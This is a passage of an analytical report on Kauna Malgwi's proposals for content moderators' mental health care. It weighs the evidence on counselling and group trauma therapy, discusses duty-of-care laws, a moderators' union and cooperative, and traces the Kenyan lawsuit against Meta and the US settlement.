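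The company had tailored the service to moderators, and 69 per cent of respondents had no concerns about confidentiality. The job was also easier in at least one respect, since only 29 per cent saw distressing content daily, whereas two thirds of the African moderators in the 2026 survey saw it several times a day. The survey was anonymous, but the company's own staff distributed it, which may have made some people more polite about the service.

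Feeling heard has some value, but it doesn't show that a treatment works. Spence and DeMarco found no significant difference in distress or general wellbeing between people who used the counselling service and people who didn't. Users did have fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, but that result was only just statistically significant and was one of three outcomes they tested. Because the survey took place at a single point in time, it can't separate the effect of counselling from differences in who chooses to go. If the most distressed moderators are the most likely to seek help, the comparison could hide a real benefit.

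The review *When Testing AI Tests Us* cites an earlier survey by Spence and colleagues that also found no significant link between using mental health services and lower distress, but did find one for talking to colleagues. That may have been difficult at Sama, where the moderator who described the 30-to-45-minute sessions swore that the atmosphere was too toxic for her to discuss anything with her colleagues.

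"Resilience training" can be more substantial than the kind Malgwi calls cursory. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) studied a programme at the outsourcing firm TaskUs, where all the authors worked. Licensed professionals and trained coaches taught moderators ways to calm themselves and cope with stress during paid time, and attendance was 80 to 90 per cent. Among the 311 moderators in the study, secondary traumatic stress did not rise significantly over roughly their first year in the job, though burnout got slightly worse. The study had no comparison group, and only 131 of the moderators had data from the last stage, so those who fared worst may have dropped out. The programme was also preventive, so even if it works, a moderator who already has PTSD would still need treatment.

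## What mental health care and reforms does she call for?

Malgwi has designed a treatment programme that she wants platforms to fund. She also wants laws that hold platforms accountable for outsourced workers' mental health. She has helped build a union and a cooperative through which workers could push for both.

### The treatment proposal

Malgwi's 2025 proposal, *A Mental Health Intervention for Data Workers*, offers help to content moderators and to the annotators and labellers who prepare data for AI systems. Zeale describes a "trauma-informed" programme for groups of these workers, which means that staff expect people to arrive with trauma and try not to set it off again. Many therapies can follow this approach, so a funder can't tell from the term which one she would use. Moderators would lead some of the group sessions, according to Abdelkadir and colleagues.

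Professionals would presumably provide the rest. An undated advert, Corporate Staffing Services' *Psychologist Job Digital Rights & Mental Health Initiative*, seeks a part-time psychologist in Nairobi to assess data workers, counsel them individually or in groups, and run workshops. The employer appears to be the initiative Malgwi founded. Applicants need a degree in clinical or counselling psychology and registration with a Kenyan professional body. This is a clearer standard than Sama has published for its own counsellors.

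Malgwi's introduction to the proposal does not give the group size, number of sessions, cost or measures of success, and neither Zeale nor Abdelkadir and colleagues provide them. A funder would need these details to work out how many people the programme could treat and whether it had helped.

She might prefer groups because they require fewer therapist hours. One therapist could treat ten people together in ten 90-minute sessions, or 15 hours, whereas giving each of them ten hours of individual therapy would take 100. By this rough estimate, treating the roughly 117 former moderators whom Kanyanya classed as having severe PTSD would take 180 hours in groups, compared with 1,170 individually.

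Malgwi has probably run at most a small pilot of the programme, and she does not appear to have published an evaluation of it. In her conference abstract, she mentions a "pilot Collective Care Program" that combines clinical care with political advocacy, but she doesn't report how many people it treated or whether they got better. In April 2026, in *The Silent Toll of AI Safety*, she was still looking for clinicians to help develop treatment protocols, and she described a platform for peer support and professional help as an ultimate goal.

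In her proposal, Malgwi cites the death of a Nigerian colleague in March 2025 as evidence of urgency. The colleague was probably Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi, a TikTok worker in Kenya whom Fairwork's *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi* (2025) commemorates. A newspaper headline that Fairwork cites describes Olubunmi as "desperate to go home", which a treatment programme alone could not have made possible.

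### Does group treatment work?

The nearest evidence comes from Ethiopia, where the Center for Victims of Torture (CVT) runs ten-week counselling groups for people affected by war. The groups work first on safety, then on remembrance and mourning, and then on reconnecting with other people. CVT's *Benefits of Group Counseling for Conflict-Affected Populations in Ethiopia* reports that symptoms had fallen substantially three months after the groups ended. On a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("almost always"), average post-traumatic symptoms fell from 3.1 to 1.8 in Tigray, from 3.2 to 2.0 in Amhara and from 3.0 to 1.8 in Gambella.

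Part of that improvement might have happened anyway, since people tend to seek help when they feel worst and many would get somewhat better without it. CVT had no comparison group. It also reached only 9 to 17 per cent of the people who had completed the groups. Because the results were similar across different kinds of clients, CVT believes the rest did about as well, but those results came only from people it had reached.

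Bryant and colleagues used a stronger design, a randomised trial with women in urban Kenya who had experienced gender-based violence. Community workers without clinical training gave up to five sessions of a behavioural treatment, and after three months the women's distress had fallen moderately more than that of women who received enhanced usual care. This makes it more plausible that moderators could lead some sessions, as Malgwi proposes. But the trial measured general distress and did not test groups led by people with trauma of their own.

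Other researchers are studying treatments closer to hers. *Community-Delivered, Task-Shifted Trauma-Focused Intervention for Youth in Northwest Nigeria* (Abdullahi, Summayyah and colleagues, 2026) evaluated ten group sessions of trauma-focused cognitive behavioural therapy in a study of 412 young people. Hidrobo has planned a randomised trial of group therapy in rural Ethiopia that will measure post-traumatic stress one month and twelve months after treatment. A twelve-month follow-up would be useful for moderators, because many were still unwell a year after leaving.

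None of these studies included moderators, who differ from the participants in at least two ways. A moderator who returns to the queue after a session will see more of the material that caused the symptoms, though this is no reason to think treatment would fail, since CVT's clients often lived with continuing insecurity too. The members of a group might also be colleagues, and a moderator who fears that a counsellor will talk to managers has the same reason to worry about nine co-workers. Malgwi could reduce this risk by mixing people from different firms or treating former moderators first.

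### What moderators asked for

Malgwi's emphasis on professional care fits what other moderators want. Most of the moderators Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed wanted enough time with skilled therapists, particularly ones "trained with trauma", as Jelani put it. Because of the leaks they described, they asked for therapists from outside companies, who wouldn't have to fear the moderators' managers. Mahdi suggested that therapists call once or twice a week, even on days off, instead of waiting for moderators to ask for help. Moderators also wanted care to continue for 6 to 12 months after they left.

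Malgwi's programme would be independent of the outsourcing firms but not neutral, because she is also a union leader. Some moderators might trust it more for that reason, while others might stay away in case their employer took attendance as a sign of union membership. Keeping the programme's premises and records separate from the union's would help.

Mahdi also wanted firms to screen applicants for earlier trauma. This could protect some people, but it would exclude many speakers of the languages that platforms need, because Tigrinya and Hausa speakers are more likely than most people to have lived through a conflict. It would also give applicants a reason to lie. Abdelkadir and colleagues make the better suggestion that outside clinicians assess moderators every quarter and that firms reduce the exposure of anyone in distress. However, moderators would hide their symptoms if a lighter workload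 meant lower pay.

Badru, who moderated for TikTok, doubted that talking would be enough. "When I tell [the therapist] my problem, who will deal with my problem?" he asked. One of his problems was an expired work permit. Malgwi's programme could treat the anxiety this caused, but only his employer and the immigration office could renew the permit.

### Making platforms responsible

Malgwi urges Meta and every other platform that benefits from data workers to "invest in and implement" mental health programmes. Investing fits what moderators want better than implementing does, since a programme run by Meta could have the same problems of trust as Sama's. Platforms could instead pay into a fund that an outside body uses to hire clinicians, and be told only the number of sessions.

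She also wants laws that impose a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to protect workers from foreseeable harm, though she poses this as a question for legal experts. Such a law would need to define those steps and make platforms responsible for workers employed by other companies.

The Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators, which launched in Nairobi in April 2025, calls for more specific reforms. TimesLIVE's *Big Tech content moderators unite to tackle mental trauma* reports that the alliance's eight protocols include limits on exposure time, realistic quotas, counselling at any hour, living wages and the right to join a union. Telus, an outsourcing firm that works for TikTok and Meta, said it already complied. But one of its moderators in Turkey said that team leaders come looking for people whose wellness breaks run too long, so enforcing a law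 would require inspectors to talk to moderators as well as read policies.

Telus also estimated that distressing material makes up less than 5 per cent of what its moderators review. That may well be true, but a moderator who handles 500 tickets a day could still see almost 25 distressing ones.

Malgwi is also trying to use an existing law, the European Union's data protection regulation, which gives people a right to see the personal data that a company holds about them. Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026), a group that includes her and four other members of the African Content Moderators Union, used the regulation to audit moderators' working conditions in Kenya and Nigeria. Moderators' performance records could help show who set the disputed 50-second target.

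The Kenyan government may be reluctant to go further because it wants outsourcing to help create a million jobs over five years. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that the government has effectively taken Meta's side to attract those jobs. A strict law in one country could also send the work elsewhere, as happened when Meta moved moderation to Ghana. So a duty of care would probably work best if it applied where platforms have their headquarters or most valuable markets.

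Platforms could also employ moderators directly, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights recommended in its 2020 report *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* Meta could then hardly deny that it owed them a duty of care. This reform would be simpler than Malgwi's and probably more expensive.

### The union and the cooperative

More than 150 moderators who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT founded the African Content Moderators Union in Nairobi in May 2023, with support from the Communications Workers' Union of Kenya. Daniel Motaung, who had already sued Meta and Sama, helped set it up. Organisers told The Japan Times (2023) that some members feared losing their jobs if their membership became known. A firm may also be able to stop workers' pay without dismissing them. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* describes workers "placed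 on the bench", meaning suspended without pay but still on call.

In her conference abstract, Malgwi writes that PTSD diagnoses "became bargaining chips for hazard pay". She doesn't say whether anyone received it. The tactic makes sense for a union, but it is awkward for a clinician, because employers will trust a diagnosis less if it brings a raise. Hazard pay also doesn't make the work safer, so a daily limit on the violent tickets each moderator sees would do more for new recruits.

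Malgwi also co-founded the Gammayyar African Tech Workers Cooperative, which she calls Nigeria's first cooperative of tech workers. Its members would own and govern the business, set fairer pay and treat mental health protection as part of running it. They would also pool money for mental health care so they would not have to rely on a platform to provide it.

In *The Silent Toll of AI Safety*, a 2024 essay published by the Platform Cooperativism Consortium, former Sama moderator Kauna Malgwi acknowledges obstacles to reform. She writes that buyers choose cheap vendors over ethical ones, worker-led businesses lack capital and access to the market, and regulators rarely consider psychological harm. She adds that many workers fear for their jobs if they join a cooperative.

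Price is probably the hardest problem. If members voted to spend 100 seconds on each ticket instead of 50, the labour cost per ticket would double even before they raised their pay. Meta could afford that, but a purchasing manager comparing bids would have little reason to accept it. Malgwi doesn't name a client in her essay. She argues that if nobody backs the cooperative, the greater danger is that the outsourcing system will carry on as before, rather than that the idea will have failed. This seems too generous to the idea, because a cooperative without a contract can't protect anyone, and one that wins a contract by matching the cheapest bid may have to impose the same quotas on its own members.

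A duty of care would therefore help the cooperative too. If every vendor had to limit exposure and pay for treatment, the cooperative would no longer be at a disadvantage for doing so.

### Is this an AI safety matter?

Malgwi calls the treatment of moderators "an ethical AI issue". She mostly uses "AI safety" to mean keeping harmful material away from users, which is narrower than the usual meaning. Moderators' work is still connected to AI, because their decisions train the software that filters posts. Kenyan workers at Sama also labelled violent and abusive text to make ChatGPT safer.

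She argues on moral grounds that a safety system that depends on the psychological destruction of its workers is exploitative and doesn't deserve to be called safe. She also makes the practical argument that burnt-out or traumatised moderators are less accurate, so they let more hate speech through or remove legitimate political speech.

The practical argument is plausible, but she gives no data for it, and neither her interviews nor the survey she co-wrote measured accuracy. The closest support is a remark in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inside the hidden battles of Africa's gig workers*, which reports that managers cut the time per ticket from 70 seconds to 50, that moderators make more errors when they have to rush. That would be a reason to slow the queue down, but the remark concerns speed rather than trauma and includes no figures on errors.

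Trauma might lead a hypervigilant moderator to remove too much and a numb one to remove too little, though some people may become numb so that they can keep applying the rules correctly. Protective tools can also reduce accuracy. Zeyneb, a former TikTok moderator, said that a tool that greys out part of an image made her miss violations.

Platforms could test Malgwi's claim fairly easily, since they already score moderators' decisions. Holding the type of ticket and the time allowed constant, an independent researcher could compare those scores with regular CORE-10 results to see whether a person's accuracy falls as distress rises. Until somebody does this, the moral argument is the stronger one, because it would hold even if traumatised moderators were perfectly accurate.

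### The moderators' lawsuit in Kenya

Malgwi is also trying to hold Meta responsible in court. Her biography at the Platform Cooperativism Consortium says she gained international attention by suing Facebook. It doesn't name the case, but the case is presumably *Arendse & 182 others v Meta*, which Sama's dismissed moderators brought in March 2023. An earlier ruling has "42 others" in its title, so more people probably joined, and news reports give totals from 183 to 187.

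The moderators say that Sama's layoffs were unlawful and meant to punish workers for organising, and that Meta told Majorel, its next contractor, not to hire them. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) reports that they also complain of inadequate medical cover and of earning about $2.20 an hour when moderators in other countries earned $18 to $20. The court heard that the cover was around 50,000 shillings for a moderator and 75,000 for some. At the 2020 exchange rate, 50,000 shillings was about $470, less than a month's pay for a foreign recruit. If that figure is right, it is much easier to believe the complaint that the insurance could barely pay for treatment. Meta, Sama and Majorel deny the claims and say that professionals looked after the moderators' mental health.

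Meta first argued that a Kenyan court could not hear the case because Meta is not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. The Employment and Labour Relations Court rejected this in April 2023. In June it made the interim order for psychiatric care and called Meta the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked in Facebook's own software.

According to Nothias, a researcher at New York University, Meta agreed in August 2023 to confidential mediation under Willy Mutunga, a former chief justice of Kenya, with 21 days to reach a settlement. The talks failed that autumn. "The respondents were buying time and not being genuine," said Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lead lawyer, giving one side's account of a confidential process. The moderators then asked the court to hold Meta in contempt, but it refused in December.

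In September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that the labour court could hear both this case and Motaung's. The ruling was an important but narrow victory, because it meant Meta could face trial in Kenya but left open whether the company had harmed anyone or owed them money.

More than two years later, in November 2026, the moderators were still waiting for a ruling from the labour court. The court had postponed its February ruling without setting a new date, and according to Zeale, the moderators considered asking Kenya's chief justice to intervene.

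Press reports sometimes confuse this lawsuit with others. TechCabal's *Meta's ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya* gives a sum that appears to come from a separate case about hate speech in Ethiopia, whose petitioners want a victims' fund of that size. The 30 people in Muthoni's headline sued in 2026, mainly over data work that included footage from Meta's smart glasses.

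In November 2026 the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called for compensation for data workers, investigations into the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. It argued that workers are left to pursue a contractor while the company that benefits remains beyond their reach, Ngugi reported. Its position is close to Malgwi's but isn't independent support for hers, because Radio Generation's *Mutemi* identifies the moderators' lawyer as the Oversight Lab's executive director.

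### The American settlement

Moderators in the United States got much more. In 2020 Facebook paid a $52 million settlement to American moderators with long-term mental health problems, TimesLIVE reports. Abdelkadir and colleagues write that thousands of moderators received money and that those in the US can skip graphic content. Neither TimesLIVE nor Abdelkadir and colleagues say how much of the settlement was for treatment or what care it had to pay for.

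Malgwi and her colleagues in Nairobi got nothing from the settlement, although they were applying Facebook's rules at the time. If 5,000 people shared the money equally, each would get $10,400 before any legal fees, which might pay for a long course of therapy but would not replace much lost income. However, Meta could hardly have objected in an American court that it was based in another country, the argument that delayed the Kenyan case until September 2024.
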